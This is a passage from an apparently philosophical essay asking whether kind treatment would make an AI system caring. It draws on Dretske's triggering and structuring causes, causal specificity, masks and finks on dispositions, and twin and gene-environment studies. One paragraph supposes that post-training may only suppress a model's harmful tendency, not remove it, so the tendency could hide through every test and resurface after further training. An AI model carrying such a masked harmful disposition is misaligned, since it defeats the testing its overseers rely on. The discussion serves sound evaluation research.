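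She looks instead for a difference in the world. She thinks a good explanation mentions little and makes the effect much more stable. To measure stability, she imagines many worlds that differ from ours through small physical changes, and counts those in which the effect still occurs. She then puts the proposed cause back wherever a change had removed it, and counts again. In a forest, many small changes would have stopped someone from dropping a cigarette, so putting the cigarette back adds many fires, but hardly any would have removed the oxygen, so putting the oxygen back adds almost none. In a factory that pumps out its oxygen, the oxygen could easily have been absent, so putting it back would add many fires.

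The result depends on which changes count as small, and Franklin-Hall does not insist that there is one objectively correct set of worlds. Still, her account shows a real difference between children and AI systems. Many small changes to a child's life could have given the child harsher parents, but few would have removed the capacity to become attached to them. In an AI project, a different choice of data or scoring might determine whether the machinery for responding to kindness forms at all. That makes the machinery more like a cause, as oxygen is in the factory fire, than a background condition, as oxygen is in the forest fire.

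### Whether all of them are equally causes

Egalitarians about causation hold that every factor without which an effect would not have happened is equally a cause of it. In Bebb and Beebee's example, the causes of an email being sent include pressing "send", the electricity supply, the oxygen in the room, the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion. If Venusian scientists, used to lightning but not to oxygen, watched a forest fire on Earth, they would presumably blame the oxygen, while the local rangers blamed the lightning. An egalitarian would say that both groups had found a cause and differed only in which causes interested them.

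The position has practical attractions. A court may want to establish what harm a person's negligence did before deciding whether the person deserves blame, and it can't do this if blame is already part of what "cause" means. But people don't seem to talk like egalitarians. If Jack promises to water a neighbour's plant and forgets, people say that his failure killed it. They don't say this about the Queen, although the plant would also have lived if she had watered it.

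Egalitarians can answer that people are mistaken about the Queen, or that they leave her out only because she isn't worth mentioning. Bebb and Beebee think the existing experiments cannot easily settle this, because their questions were rarely designed to separate what participants believe from what they find worth saying. Woodward doubts that there is a single concept of causation. He thinks people make several kinds of causal judgement for different purposes, and only some pick out one factor.

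### From one background to another

Whoever is right about the word "cause", a factor that people single out in one population need not produce the effect in a population with a different background. In the kitchen, the contrast for striking a match was 0.9. In a vacuum, no struck match burns and no unstruck match burns, so the contrast is zero. The kitchen figure was perfectly accurate, and striking another ten thousand matches in the kitchen would not have revealed the problem. (The head of a match contains a chemical that supplies some oxygen, so the head may flare for a moment even though the stick won't burn. To predict that, one has to know what is in the match head.)

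Some causal relationships hold in very different circumstances. Woodward's example is Coulomb's law, which relates the force between two electric charges to their size and distance, and holds however common or rare such charges are. Relationships like this are valuable because people can use them in new circumstances. But finding out whether a relationship is this stable takes evidence from different background conditions, or an understanding of how it works.

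Kind upbringing can be put through the same arithmetic with invented numbers. Suppose that 80 of every 100 children from loving homes grow up kind, against 50 of every 100 from harsh homes, and that the children are otherwise alike. The contrast for a loving upbringing is 0.3. To find out whether this effect depends on the child's machinery, one needs what Cheng and Novick call an interaction contrast, which is one contrast minus another:

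(effect of loving upbringing with the machinery) − (effect of loving upbringing without it)

The effect of striking a match is 0.9 with oxygen and 0 without it, so the whole effect depends on the oxygen. For upbringing, human families show the effect of loving treatment with the machinery, which is 0.3. They provide almost no evidence about its effect without the machinery, because nearly every child has the machinery. That effect might be zero. It might also be 0.3, if loving treatment works through something that any capable learner has. It could even be negative, for instance if lenient scoring taught an AI system that bad behavior has no consequences.

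Evidence from human families fits all of these possibilities equally well. A larger family study would improve the estimate of the first number but not the second. The percentages of variation that researchers attribute to genes or upbringing are limited in a similar way, because they also describe a particular population.

The same limit applies to momentary cues. The rate at which a child's cry moves human adults, however high, is only the first of the two numbers.

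### Whether the machinery is the "real" cause

People had overlooked the machinery when explaining kindness. A defender of upbringing could fairly object that calling the machinery the real cause, and upbringing only its trigger, makes the same kind of mistake, because kindness needs both.

The objection is correct. In Mackie's terms, neither the machinery nor the upbringing is sufficient for kindness. If every child had equally loving parents and only the machinery varied, people would credit the machinery and forget about the parents. Calling the upbringing a trigger and whatever arranged the machinery a structuring cause distinguishes their roles but doesn't rank them. An engineer who took the machinery for the real cause might build humanlike instincts into an AI and then neglect its training, but the instincts alone would not be enough, just as oxygen alone does not light a match. Byrnes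 avoids this error by asking for both social instincts and suitable life experience.

Franklin-Hall gives an example from biology in which neither genes nor environment always deserves the credit. Biologists say that temperature determines a turtle's sex, because warm eggs produce females and cool eggs produce males, but that chromosomes determine a mammal's. Both factors matter in both animals. A turtle's response to temperature depends on its genes, and crocodiles respond differently, with males at moderate temperatures and females at the extremes. A mammal's sexual development depends on conditions in the womb as well as on its chromosomes. Temperature can matter to a turtle's sex even though a mother cat's temperature is no guide to the sex of her kittens.

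The detached lever argument requires only that the effect of upbringing depends on machinery that an AI may lack. It doesn't require deciding whether upbringing or the machinery matters more. It still makes practical sense to ask about the machinery first, because developers know how they treat an AI system but don't know whether it has anything that would respond as a child does.

Woodward describes a case in which a lasting condition may be the better target for intervention. Malnutrition weakens the immune system, and any of many infections can then kill the patient. A doctor filling in the death certificate will probably name the infection, while a public health researcher may name the malnutrition. Both were needed to cause the death, but feeding people is probably a better way to prevent deaths than fighting each infection separately.

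Care might work in a similar way, with a single mechanism that responds to many cues, such as a cry, a frightened face or a request for help. In that case, developers would gain more from building and testing the mechanism than from looking for the most effective cue. But an AI system might instead have learned a separate response to each cue, with nothing like a general concern for others behind them. Developers would then have to test the cues one by one, and a caring response to a crying child would be weak evidence of how the system would treat an adult who was suffering quietly.

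## Triggers, structuring causes and the basis of a disposition

When a baby's cry triggers a father to get out of bed, the cry is a cause of his getting up, since he would have slept on without it. People go wrong when they treat the trigger as the whole cause and expect the same response wherever it occurs, or when they think something in the sound explains why the father picks the baby up instead of covering his ears. A fawn's bleat brings its mother, but it can also bring a coyote. Both animals hear the same sound, so a difference between them must explain why one feeds the fawn and the other eats it.

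### Dretske's two kinds of cause

The philosopher Fred Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause is an event that an effect regularly follows, and a structuring cause is whatever makes the triggering cause produce that effect. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement triggers the cursor's movement, and the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes. The same trigger can have different effects when the structuring cause differs. Pressing the space bar adds a space in a word processor, pauses a film in a video player and makes the hero jump in many games.

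Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction between triggering and structuring causes with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68°F. The drop in temperature explains why the thermostat enters a certain internal state now, and therefore why the heater comes on now. It doesn't explain why that state turns on the heater rather than the washing machine, which depends on how someone wired the thermostat earlier.

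Ludwig adds that the person who did the wiring is a cause of the heater coming on tonight, just as the cold is. The wiring work was also a triggering cause of the change in how the thermostat was connected. An event is therefore a structuring cause only in relation to some later effect.

A loving childhood can be a structuring cause of an adult's kindness if it helps shape the adult so that a stranger's cry leads them to help. But each act of parental love is also a trigger, acting on mechanisms the child already has. *Naturalising Agent Causation* similarly explains an organism's behaviour by looking beyond the trigger to the reasons the organism is configured to respond that way, which include its own past and its ancestors'. People who hope to raise a kind AI want their treatment of it to be a structuring cause too, but this requires an earlier structuring cause, such as the design of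 the training process or the text used in pretraining.

Dretske used the distinction to address a problem about beliefs, which seem to have nothing left to explain if nerve cells trigger every bodily movement. He answered that beliefs help to explain why an internal state produces one movement and not another. On his theory, as Ludwig describes it, an internal state becomes a belief when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. For example, a brain state that occurs when the baby is hungry might come to control a parent's reaching for the bottle because it indicates hunger.

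Ludwig rejects this theory because it turns every explanation of an action by the agent's reasons into a claim about the agent's learning history. Yet we could explain the actions of someone who had existed for only five minutes by citing their reasons. Ludwig also objects that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. People who believe you have insulted them may do nothing, hit you or plot against you, depending on what else they believe and want.

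These objections don't refute the distinction between triggering and structuring causes, but they do bear on care. If Ludwig is right about the five-minute person, then whether someone cares depends on how they are organised now, and an AI that came to care through a very unhuman process would still care. The insult case suggests that testing whether a model recognises suffering won't establish whether it cares, since a torturer may recognise pain as accurately as a nurse does.

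### The switch and the dial

James Woodward compares two controls on a radio. The on/off switch determines whether there is any sound, and the dial determines which programme plays. Both cause what the listener hears, but the dial has more causal specificity, meaning that changing it gives finer control over which of many possible effects occurs.

Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned this idea into a number using information theory:

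specificity of C for E = H(E) − H(E | C)

H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect E, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. H(E | C) is the average uncertainty about E that remains after someone sets the cause C to a known value. H(E) minus H(E | C) measures how much control over the effect one gets by controlling the cause.

Suppose the dial stays on one station and a coin toss sets the switch to on or off. The listener hears either that station or silence, each with probability one half, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the switch's position removes all of it, so the switch carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Now suppose the radio stays on and the dial is set at random to one of eight equally likely stations. The uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and knowing the dial's position removes all of it, so the dial carries 3 bits.

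If both controls vary in this way at once, silence has a probability of one half and each station one sixteenth, so the total uncertainty is 2.5 bits. The switch still carries 1 bit, but the dial now carries only 1.5 bits, because half the time the radio is off and turning the dial does nothing. A control can be very specific in one setting and have much less effect in another.

Griffiths and colleagues show that a cause's specificity is well defined only once we specify how probable each of its states is. If the switch is on 99% of the time, it carries only about 0.08 bits, even though the wiring hasn't changed. A factor that rarely varies scores near zero, just as oxygen was left out of the explanation of the match.

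A cue that is simply present or absent can never carry more than 1 bit, however elaborate the response. Suppose a parent who wakes to a cry does one of eight things, such as feeding the baby or changing it, and each is equally likely. Choosing among them takes 3 bits, and a plain alarm could not supply that much. The parent has to get the rest from elsewhere, perhaps from the time since the last feed. (Real cries vary in pitch and urgency, so they may carry more than an alarm would.)

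However, a cause can score highly without supplying the content. Turning the dial selects one of eight programmes that people in studios made. A user's message to a language model works like a very fine dial, since changing a few words can change the whole answer. A model that answers a sad message gently and an angry one calmly is responding specifically, but it can give both replies only because training had already made them possible.

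### Permissive and instructive causes

Developmental biologists similarly distinguish permissive causes, which allow cells to follow a course of development they are already prepared for, from instructive causes, which affect which course they take. Woodward suggested that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones.

The labels "instructive" and "permissive" need care, because the same cause can be instructive about one feature of an outcome and permissive about another. Biologists switched on the mouse gene Pax6, which helps to start eye development, in parts of a fruit fly where eyes do not normally grow. Eyes grew there, but they were the many-faceted eyes of a fly. Pax6 was instructive about which organ grew, because it made the difference between an eye and no eye, but it was only permissive about how the eye was built, which the fly's own genes determined.

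Upbringing could have a similar mixture of effects. Parents might have a lot of influence over whom a child learns to trust, for instance, but very little over whether the child can trust anyone. The question of whether upbringing shapes character is therefore too vague to answer unless we specify which feature of character we mean and what the alternatives are.

Philosophers disagree about how to measure the contrast between instructive and permissive causes. Brett Calcott, who helped develop the information measure, argued that this contrast does not neatly match the one between high and low specificity. He proposed measuring how switch-like a permissive cause is, and treated an instructive cause as one that controls how another cause is related to its effect. An instructive cause in this sense is close to Dretske's structuring cause, since rewiring a thermostat changes what effect the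 cold has. Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, replied that Calcott relied too heavily on one part of Woodward's account, and that a new measure Calcott introduced partly repeated another part of it.

The dispute is about how to classify causes, and both sides accept that permissive causes are causes. According to BJPS Review of Books' *Kolja Ehrenstein, Causal Pluralism in the Life Sciences*, Ehrenstein goes further and denies that the contrast marks two kinds of causation. On that view, a cry and an evolved brain cause care in the same sense, though they play different roles.

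### What a disposition rests on

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Fragility is a disposition, and philosophers describe dispositions by their stimulus, such as being struck, and their manifestation, such as shattering. The causal basis of a disposition is whatever in the object combines with the stimulus to produce the manifestation. In glass, the basis is how the molecules are bonded. For a disposition to care, the stimulus is a momentary cue, the manifestation is being moved to help, and the basis is the machinery that responds to the cue.

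Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, hold that every disposition has a causal basis, that the disposition is distinct from its basis, and that the disposition itself is not causally active. Things with quite different structures can be fragile, which is one reason to think a disposition and its basis are distinct. And if the bonding in a glass and the blow are together enough to break it, fragility seems to have no further causal role. Other philosophers dispute this last step, some by identifying the disposition with its basis. But Prior, Pargetter and Jackson are right to distinguish the two in explanations. If we hear that someone helped because she is kind, we learn what else to expect of her but very little about how her kindness works.

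Early attempts to define dispositions ran into trouble with cases that never arise. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted to tie scientific words to observation, proposed a rule on which a thing that someone puts into water is soluble if and only if it dissolves. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out, the rule is silent about a sugar lump that stays in its bowl. Later philosophers turned to what would happen, and the simplest version of their idea is this:

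An object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C occurred.

This definition suits AI safety better than Carnap's rule because many of the circumstances that matter most, such as an AI having great power over people, have not occurred. However, the definition has counterexamples.

### Masks, mimics and finks

A fragile glass packed in padding doesn't break when struck, but most people would say that it is still fragile. The padding is a mask, something that stops a disposition from manifesting without removing it. Similarly, a kind prison guard under orders not to speak to prisoners may walk past a weeping man every night and still be kind.

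David Lewis invented the Hater of Styrofoam to show the opposite problem. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and the Hater, listening nearby, rushes over and tears it apart. The dish breaks when struck even though it isn't fragile. Philosophers call the Hater a mimic, or mimicker, because he produces the manifestation without the disposition. Similarly, a swindler who gives generously to a charity to win its donors' confidence shows the outward signs of care without caring. An experimenter who measured only donations would rate him as more caring than the prison guard.

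A third difficulty comes from what philosophers call finks, where the stimulus changes the disposition. In the standard example, a device senses that someone is about to touch a live wire and cuts the current before they do. Power may affect some people similarly. A junior official may be sincerely disposed to show mercy to anyone under his command, but may lose that disposition once he has people to command. An earlier test would have measured his disposition accurately but would not have helped predict how he would rule.

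Lewis tried to repair the definition by adding the causal basis. On his account, roughly, an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that, if the object kept it long enough, would join with the stimulus to cause the manifestation. This handles finks, since the wire counts as live if its free electrons would conduct the current when the device did not interfere. It does not handle masks, because the padded glass keeps its molecular structure and still doesn't break.

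To deal with mimics, Lewis added the requirement that the manifestation come about by a direct and standard process, which rules out a visit from the Hater. This would also rule out the swindler, whose gifts come from greed. But the requirement is hard to apply to an AI system, because nobody yet knows what the standard process for artificial care would be, or whether there is one.

Choi and Gundersen defend the simple definition instead. They say that the padded glass is disposed to break when struck without padding, but not simply when struck. They would presumably say that the guard is disposed to comfort prisoners when no orders forbid it. Spelling out the circumstances is useful because "This model helps people when its instructions allow it and it has no competing goal" is more informative than "This model is disposed to help people".

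It is harder to tell whether an object has a disposition when the mask is inside the object. Some philosophers think a person is not disposed to help if something in them would always stop them from helping. Ashwell (2010) argues that anyone who accepts masks and finks should accept internal ones too. The case of a very shy man who longs to help strangers but never dares to speak to them seems to support Ashwell's view. In a language model, post-training might remove a tendency that the base model had, or only suppress it. A model with the tendency removed and one with it suppressed could behave identically in every test so far, but differ after a little more training if that training weakened the suppression. The same could be true of a suppressed tendency to do harm.

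Developers have one advantage over people who study human character, because they can copy a network exactly, as nobody can copy the prison guard, and run the copies with different instructions. If one copy helps and another doesn't, the difference in behaviour must come from the instructions or from chance, and repeated runs can reduce the role of chance.

### Care with a different basis

Glass, china and a house of cards are all fragile, but their structures have very little in common. If one disposition can have such different bases, care might too, and it might not require the biology that Thagard found missing in computers.

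That is no reason to think that any particular AI system cares, though. Many materials can be fragile, but that doesn't make a rubber ball fragile. And a mechanism that produced help only as a means to praise would not be a basis for care, whatever it was made of.

Philosophers call the general idea multiple realizability, and they disagree about what it implies for explanation. Ross writes in *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective* that some philosophers have used it to argue that sciences such as psychology are independent of physics, because their general claims hold across many different physical structures. Elliott Sober replied that neither level of detail is better in itself, and that scientists choose between them according to their interests.

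Whether we need to know the basis of a disposition to predict behaviour often depends on how far the new case is from the old ones. Someone packing a van needs to know only that the boxes contain fragile things. But although a glass swan and a sugar swan may break equally easily when dropped, only the sugar one dissolves in the rain. If human care and artificial care had different bases, they might look the same in ordinary conversation but fail under different conditions, so knowing when human care fails would be a poor guide to when a model's would. For example, people become less patient when they are tired. A language model does not get tired, but a strangely worded request might stop it from recognising that someone needs help.

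### Telling triggering from shaping

Researchers who use animals to study human illness face a related problem. *Logical fallacies in animal model research* (2017) warns that similar behaviour is not enough to make an animal a good model of a human. It separates "trigger validity", which concerns what set off a condition, from "mechanistic validity", which concerns what is producing the symptoms now. For example, a fall down the stairs may injure a person's brain, and the injury may reduce the transmission of dopamine, a chemical messenger. A rat with the same dopamine problem might be a useful model of the person's symptoms even if it never had a fall. An AI system that gives to the same charity appeal as a human shares the human's trigger but perhaps not the mechanism.

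A cue can have a lasting effect without supplying the content of a response. For example, incubation temperature can fix a turtle's sex for life, but it only selects between courses of development that the turtle's genes already allow. The signs below are therefore more convincing together than individually. A cue may also trigger one feature of a response while shaping another.

Evidence that a cue only triggers a response:

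- The system gave the same response to other cues before it ever met this one.
- Changing the details of the cue affects whether the response occurs, or how strong it is, but not what the system does.
- Systems with different histories respond to the same cue in different ways, as different programs do to the space bar.
- After the cue has gone, the system behaves like an identical copy that never met it.

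Evidence that a cue shapes a response:

- Two copies start out identical, only one receives the treatment, and they still respond differently to new situations long after the treatment has ended.
- Different treatments produce different lasting responses, such as comforting a hurt child or fetching a doctor, and not just more or less of the same one.
- The treated system can do something that no cue could get it to do before.
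- Researchers find the change that the treatment made inside the system, and the new response disappears when they reverse that change.

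## Gene–environment interaction

Cuttings from one plant share its genes, so if they grow differently in different places, the differences must come from the places or from chance. In the 1930s the botanist Jens Clausen and two colleagues took cuttings from wild Californian plants and grew some from each plant near sea level, some halfway up the Sierra Nevada and some close to the tree line. A plant's cuttings often did well at one site and badly at another.

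A graph of how one plant's cuttings grew at each altitude shows part of that plant's norm of reaction, the curve showing what one genotype (one set of genes) develops into across a range of environments. If moving up the mountain made every plant ten centimetres shorter, the curves would be parallel. When an environment affects genotypes differently, geneticists call it gene–environment interaction, and the curves spread apart or cross. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) drew such curves in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* for fruit fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome, using data on their survival at three temperatures. A few kinds did badly at every temperature, but most did better at some temperatures than at others, and their curves crossed.

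If the detached lever argument is right, upbringing and machinery interact the way genes and environment do, so kind treatment that greatly changes a child might barely change an AI. Geneticists have learned over decades that it is easy to miss a real interaction or report a false one.

### Lewontin's objection

Lewontin first published his paper in 1974, during a dispute about IQ. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued that because IQ is highly heritable, better schooling would do little to reduce differences in it. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within one population that is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin objected that a trait can be 100% heritable and still change completely when the environment does. For example, children who inherit the disease phenylketonuria cannot break down a common component of protein, and an ordinary diet damages their brains.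 A special diet started soon after birth prevents most of the damage.

He also thought it made no sense to divide a single result between causes that work together. If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks tells us nothing about who built more of the wall. Researchers avoid this problem by asking about differences between individuals instead. They use a method called analysis of variance, which starts from this equation:

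Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is one individual's score, and μ is the population average. G is the average for everyone with that individual's genotype, and E is the average for everyone in the same environment. GE is the interaction, which is what remains after adding the effects of genotype and environment, and e covers measurement error and chance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it can be divided among the parts by squaring each one and averaging it over the population.

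Lewontin's main point was that G and E are averages over a particular population. These averages change when the mix of genotypes or environments changes, even if every individual develops as before. An analysis of variance therefore describes one population in one range of environments and doesn't show how the causes would work elsewhere.

### An invented example

Suppose that a test of care gives the following scores, with no error or chance involved.

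| | Kind upbringing | Harsh upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| With the machinery | 80 | 40 |
| Without the machinery | 10 | 10 |

A researcher studies only individuals who have the machinery, half of them from kind homes. Their average care score is 60 and everyone is 20 points away from it, so the variance is 20², or 400. The researcher can truthfully report that upbringing accounts for 100% of the variation in care.

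A second researcher studies all four groups in equal numbers. The average is now 35, and the variance is (45² + 5² + 25² + 25²) / 4 = 825. It divides as follows:

- Individuals with the machinery average 60 and those without it average 10. Each is 25 points from the overall mean, so machinery contributes 25², or 625.
- Individuals from kind homes average 45 and those from harsh homes average 25. Each is 10 points from the mean, so upbringing contributes 10², or 100.
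- Adding the two effects predicts a score of 35 + 25 + 10 = 70 for someone with both advantages, but the real score is 80. The prediction is wrong by 10 points in every group, so the interaction contributes another 100.

Upbringing now explains 12% of the variance instead of 100%, although its effect hasn't changed. A kind home still adds 40 points, but only for people who have the machinery.

The shares depend on how common the machinery is. In the table below, half of each group still grows up in a kind home.

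| Population with the machinery | Total variance | From machinery | From upbringing | From interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 99% | 421 | 25 | 392 | 4 |
| 50% | 825 | 625 | 100 | 100 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When 99% of a population has the machinery, the interaction accounts for less than 1% of the variance, and most researchers would dismiss it as negligible. But because of it, the remaining 1% get no benefit from a kind home.

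Lewontin also warned against the common mistake of reading a factor's share of the variance as the amount that would disappear if everyone were alike in that factor. In the population of four equal groups, if everyone had a kind upbringing, the scores would be 80 and 10, and the variance would rise from 825 to 1,225. If everyone had a harsh one, it would fall to 225.

When norms of reaction are parallel, none of this matters, because a change in environment has the same effect on every genotype. Lewontin accepted this but thought researchers assumed parallel norms far too readily. Finding only a small interaction in an ordinary population isn't good evidence that the norms are parallel, since such a population usually covers a narrow range of genotypes and environments.

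Later writers have mostly built on Lewontin's argument. Northcott agrees that analysis of variance is a poor way to measure the strength of causes. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for failing to separate effects from the measurable factors that produce them, and thinks this hides how hard it is to get from one to the other. Lewontin went too far when he wrote that the simple form of the method had no use at all. Byrnes (2025) notes in *Heritability* that an adopted person who worries about becoming an alcoholic should ask about their biological parents more than their adoptive ones. We know this from studies that divide up variation. Lewontin's objection doesn't apply here because the person belongs to the kind of population the researchers studied.

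### Twin studies of prosocial behaviour

Identical twins share virtually all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic differences found between people. If identical twins resemble each other more in some trait, genes are a likely reason. In the simplest version of the method, researchers work from the correlation r between twins:

heritability = 2 × (r identical − r fraternal)

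shared environment = 2 × r fraternal − r identical

everything else = 1 − r identical

"Shared environment" means whatever makes children in the same home more alike, apart from their genes. "Everything else" includes illnesses, friends, chance and measurement errors.

For *The prosocial personality and its facets* (2015), Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues asked the mothers of seven-year-old twins in Israel to rate how often their children shared, helped and comforted others. For kindness, which here meant a positive attitude to other people, the correlation was 0.81 in identical twins and 0.60 in fraternal twins. The formulas give 42% for heritability, 39% for the shared environment and 19% for everything else. The researchers' fuller statistical model gave 47%, 35% and 18%.

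For concern about others' distress, the correlations were 0.78 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins, so the first formula gives an impossible heritability of 116%. Chance may partly explain this, since the genetic analysis had only 57 identical and 108 fraternal pairs. Some genes may also matter only in combinations that fraternal twins rarely share, or mothers may exaggerate how different their fraternal twins are. The fuller model gave a heritability of 76%, but the raw correlations are a reason to treat that estimate with caution.

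*Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood* (Knafo and Plomin, 2006) used a much larger sample of 9,424 pairs, whose parents rated them at ages two, three, four and seven. The shared environment accounted for 47% of the variation at age two and 3% at age seven, while the genetic share rose from 32% to 61%. *The developmental origins of a disposition toward empathy* (2008) reports the same trend in 409 pairs of toddlers, whom researchers watched react to an adult pretending to be in pain.

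Estimates of the heritability of prosocial behaviour vary with what researchers measure. According to *Parental and Genetic Contributions to Prosocial Behavior During Childhood*, heritability is higher when parents fill in questionnaires than when researchers observe behaviour. One experiment with children aged seven to nine, cited in *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, found no significant influence of genes or the shared environment on how the children compensated another child. A twin study of adults, cited in *AVPR1A Variant Associated with Preschoolers' Lower Altruistic Behavior*, found that the heritability of donations to a charity was 31%.

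*The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy*, which pools earlier twin studies, estimates that genetic differences explain 48% of the variation in how much people share others' emotions and 27% of the variation in how well they understand them. Genes therefore seem to account for more of the differences in being moved by someone's pain than in recognising it, and being moved is closer to caring.

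Parents who punish harshly tend to have less helpful children, but the harshness isn't necessarily the cause. In *Parental discipline and affection and children's prosocial behavior* (2006), Knafo and Plomin studied 9,319 twin pairs and found that genetic factors explained most of the link. Perhaps children who are difficult from birth exhaust their parents, who then punish them more harshly. The link between affectionate parenting and helpful children came mainly from the shared environment. But parents described their own feelings and provided most of the ratings of their children's behaviour, so some of this second link could come from parents who see everything in a good light.

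### Children who respond differently to the same treatment

Most twin estimates don't show whether kind treatment affects some children more than others. Knafo, Israel and Ebstein (2011), in *Heritability of children's prosocial behavior and differential susceptibility to parenting*, examined whether the effect of parenting varied with DRD4, a gene that affects how brain cells respond to dopamine. They tested whether 168 pairs of twins, aged about three and a half, would help when asked and unasked, and also had mothers rate the children. Genes accounted for 34% to 53% of the variation. None of the three measures of parenting (positive, negative and punishment without explanation) was significantly correlated with how prosocial the children were.

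The researchers then divided 167 children by whether they carried the 7-repeat version of DRD4. Among carriers only, more positive mothers rated their children as more prosocial. This is what one would expect if the gene affected how strongly children respond to parenting. However, carriers whose mothers punished them without explanation also helped more without being asked. That result doesn't support the idea that kind parenting makes children kinder, and it suggests caution about the first result.

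Three measures of parenting and three of prosocial behaviour give nine correlations. Even if parenting had no effect, nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result among the carriers. A correlation that is significant in carriers but not in other children also doesn't prove that the two groups differ, because the two correlations may be almost the same size. Jiang, Chew and Ebstein (2013), in *The role of D4 receptor gene exon III polymorphisms*, reviewed this line of research favourably but called the genetic findings provisional.

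Adoption studies can also separate the effects of genes from those of parenting, because children get their genes from one family and are raised by another. Hyde and colleagues (2016) used this method to study callous-unemotional behaviour, such as showing little guilt or empathy. In *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, a study of 8,958 twin pairs, Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020) estimated that genetic differences explained 76.5% of the variation in children's starting levels of these traits.

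Hyde and colleagues followed 561 children adopted soon after birth, typically at two days old. The biological mothers answered questions about their own serious antisocial acts. When the children were 18 months old, researchers filmed them tidying up with their adoptive mothers for three minutes. They counted remarks such as "good job" for 334 of the families. The adoptive mothers rated the children's behaviour at 27 months.

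Children whose biological mothers had behaved more antisocially were somewhat more callous (a standardised effect of 0.16, where 0 means no relation). Children whose adoptive mothers praised them more were somewhat less callous (−0.19), even after accounting for how callous they had been at 18 months. The effect of the biological mother's history also depended on praise. It was 0.24 with little praise and 0.01 with a lot.

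These results are more convincing than the DRD4 ones because the adoptive mothers had not passed on their genes to the children. But three minutes of tidying is a small sample of a mother's warmth, and few of the toddlers had serious problems. The mothers also rated the children, and those who praise more may rate more generously. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* describes a related result, in which very positive adoptive mothers protected children from a risk linked to inherited fearlessness. It came from the same 561 families, so it isn't an independent replication.

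### The record of candidate genes

DRD4 is a "candidate gene", one that researchers choose to study in advance because its biology seems relevant. The most famous interaction of this kind appeared in *Role of genotype in the cycle of violence in maltreated children*, by Avshalom Caspi and colleagues (2002). They studied 442 men from Dunedin, New Zealand, who had been followed since birth, and focused on MAOA, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down serotonin and other chemical messengers in the brain. Childhood maltreatment predicted antisocial behaviour much more strongly in men with a low-activity version of the gene. Men who had this version and had been maltreated made up 12% of the group but accounted for 44% of its convictions for violence.

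That 12% is only about fifty men, so the finding needed replication. Byrd and Manuck (2014), in *MAOA, Childhood Maltreatment, and Antisocial Behavior*, pooled 27 studies and found the interaction again in males, but not in females. In the same year, Haberstick and colleagues did not find it in a sample of more than 4,000 American men. Findings for MAOA have replicated better than those for most candidate genes, but the pooled estimate depends on which studies researchers chose to publish.

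Candidate genes for depression have a worse record. Hundreds of papers had discussed how 18 of these genes worked, and each gene had been the subject of at least ten studies. Richard Border and colleagues (2019) tested them in samples of between about 62,000 and 443,000 people. As a group, the 18 genes predicted depression no better than other genes. The researchers also found no good evidence for the interactions with experiences such as childhood trauma that earlier papers had reported.

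Researchers failed partly because they were looking for effects that were far too large. *Missing Heritability* explains that the early studies had samples in the hundreds or thousands, while most interesting traits depend on hundreds or thousands of genes, each responsible for perhaps 0.1% or 0.01% of the variation. Finding such genes takes samples in the tens or hundreds of thousands. The DRD4 study had only 167 children, so its interaction result is probably best treated as unproven. This criticism applies less to Hyde and colleagues, who used the biological mother's history instead of any single gene.

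### Hard to detect, easy to report

An interaction is hard to measure because it is a difference between two differences. Suppose a kind upbringing adds 40 points in one group of children and 30 in another. The average effect is 35 points, and the interaction is 10. If the two groups are the same size and half of each has a kind upbringing, the margin of error is twice as large for the interaction as for the average effect, because the interaction compares two differences, each based on half the children. The interaction is also 3.5 times smaller, so a study needs (3.5 × 2)², or 49, times as many children to detect it as reliably as the average effect.

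An interaction is even harder to detect if one of the groups is rare. In a random sample of 1,000 people from a population where 99% have a piece of machinery, about ten will lack it. If half of those ten had harsh homes, the researchers would be comparing five people from harsh homes with five from other homes.

The choice of scale can also create or remove an interaction. If kind treatment raises one child's score from 10 to 20 and another's from 20 to 40, its effect is 10 points in the first case and 20 in the second, which is an interaction. It also doubles both scores, which isn't one. Unless there is some reason to count points instead of ratios, nothing in the data decides between these descriptions. (An interaction in which kindness helps one child and harms another survives any such change of scale.)

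False interactions, by contrast, are easy to find. A researcher can try several genes, several kinds of bad experience and several outcomes, then look at boys and girls separately. Suppose researchers test 1,000 proposed interactions, of which ten are real, and their studies are large enough to detect one real interaction in five. They will find two real interactions and, at the 5% threshold, about 50 false ones. If journals prefer positive results, readers will mostly see those 52.

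Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller (2011) reviewed the first ten years of psychiatric research on interactions between candidate genes and environments. They found that 96% of papers proposing a new interaction reported a significant result, compared with 27% of replication attempts. Real interactions may well be common, but a single small study that reports one is weak evidence that it exists.

### How much parents shape adult character

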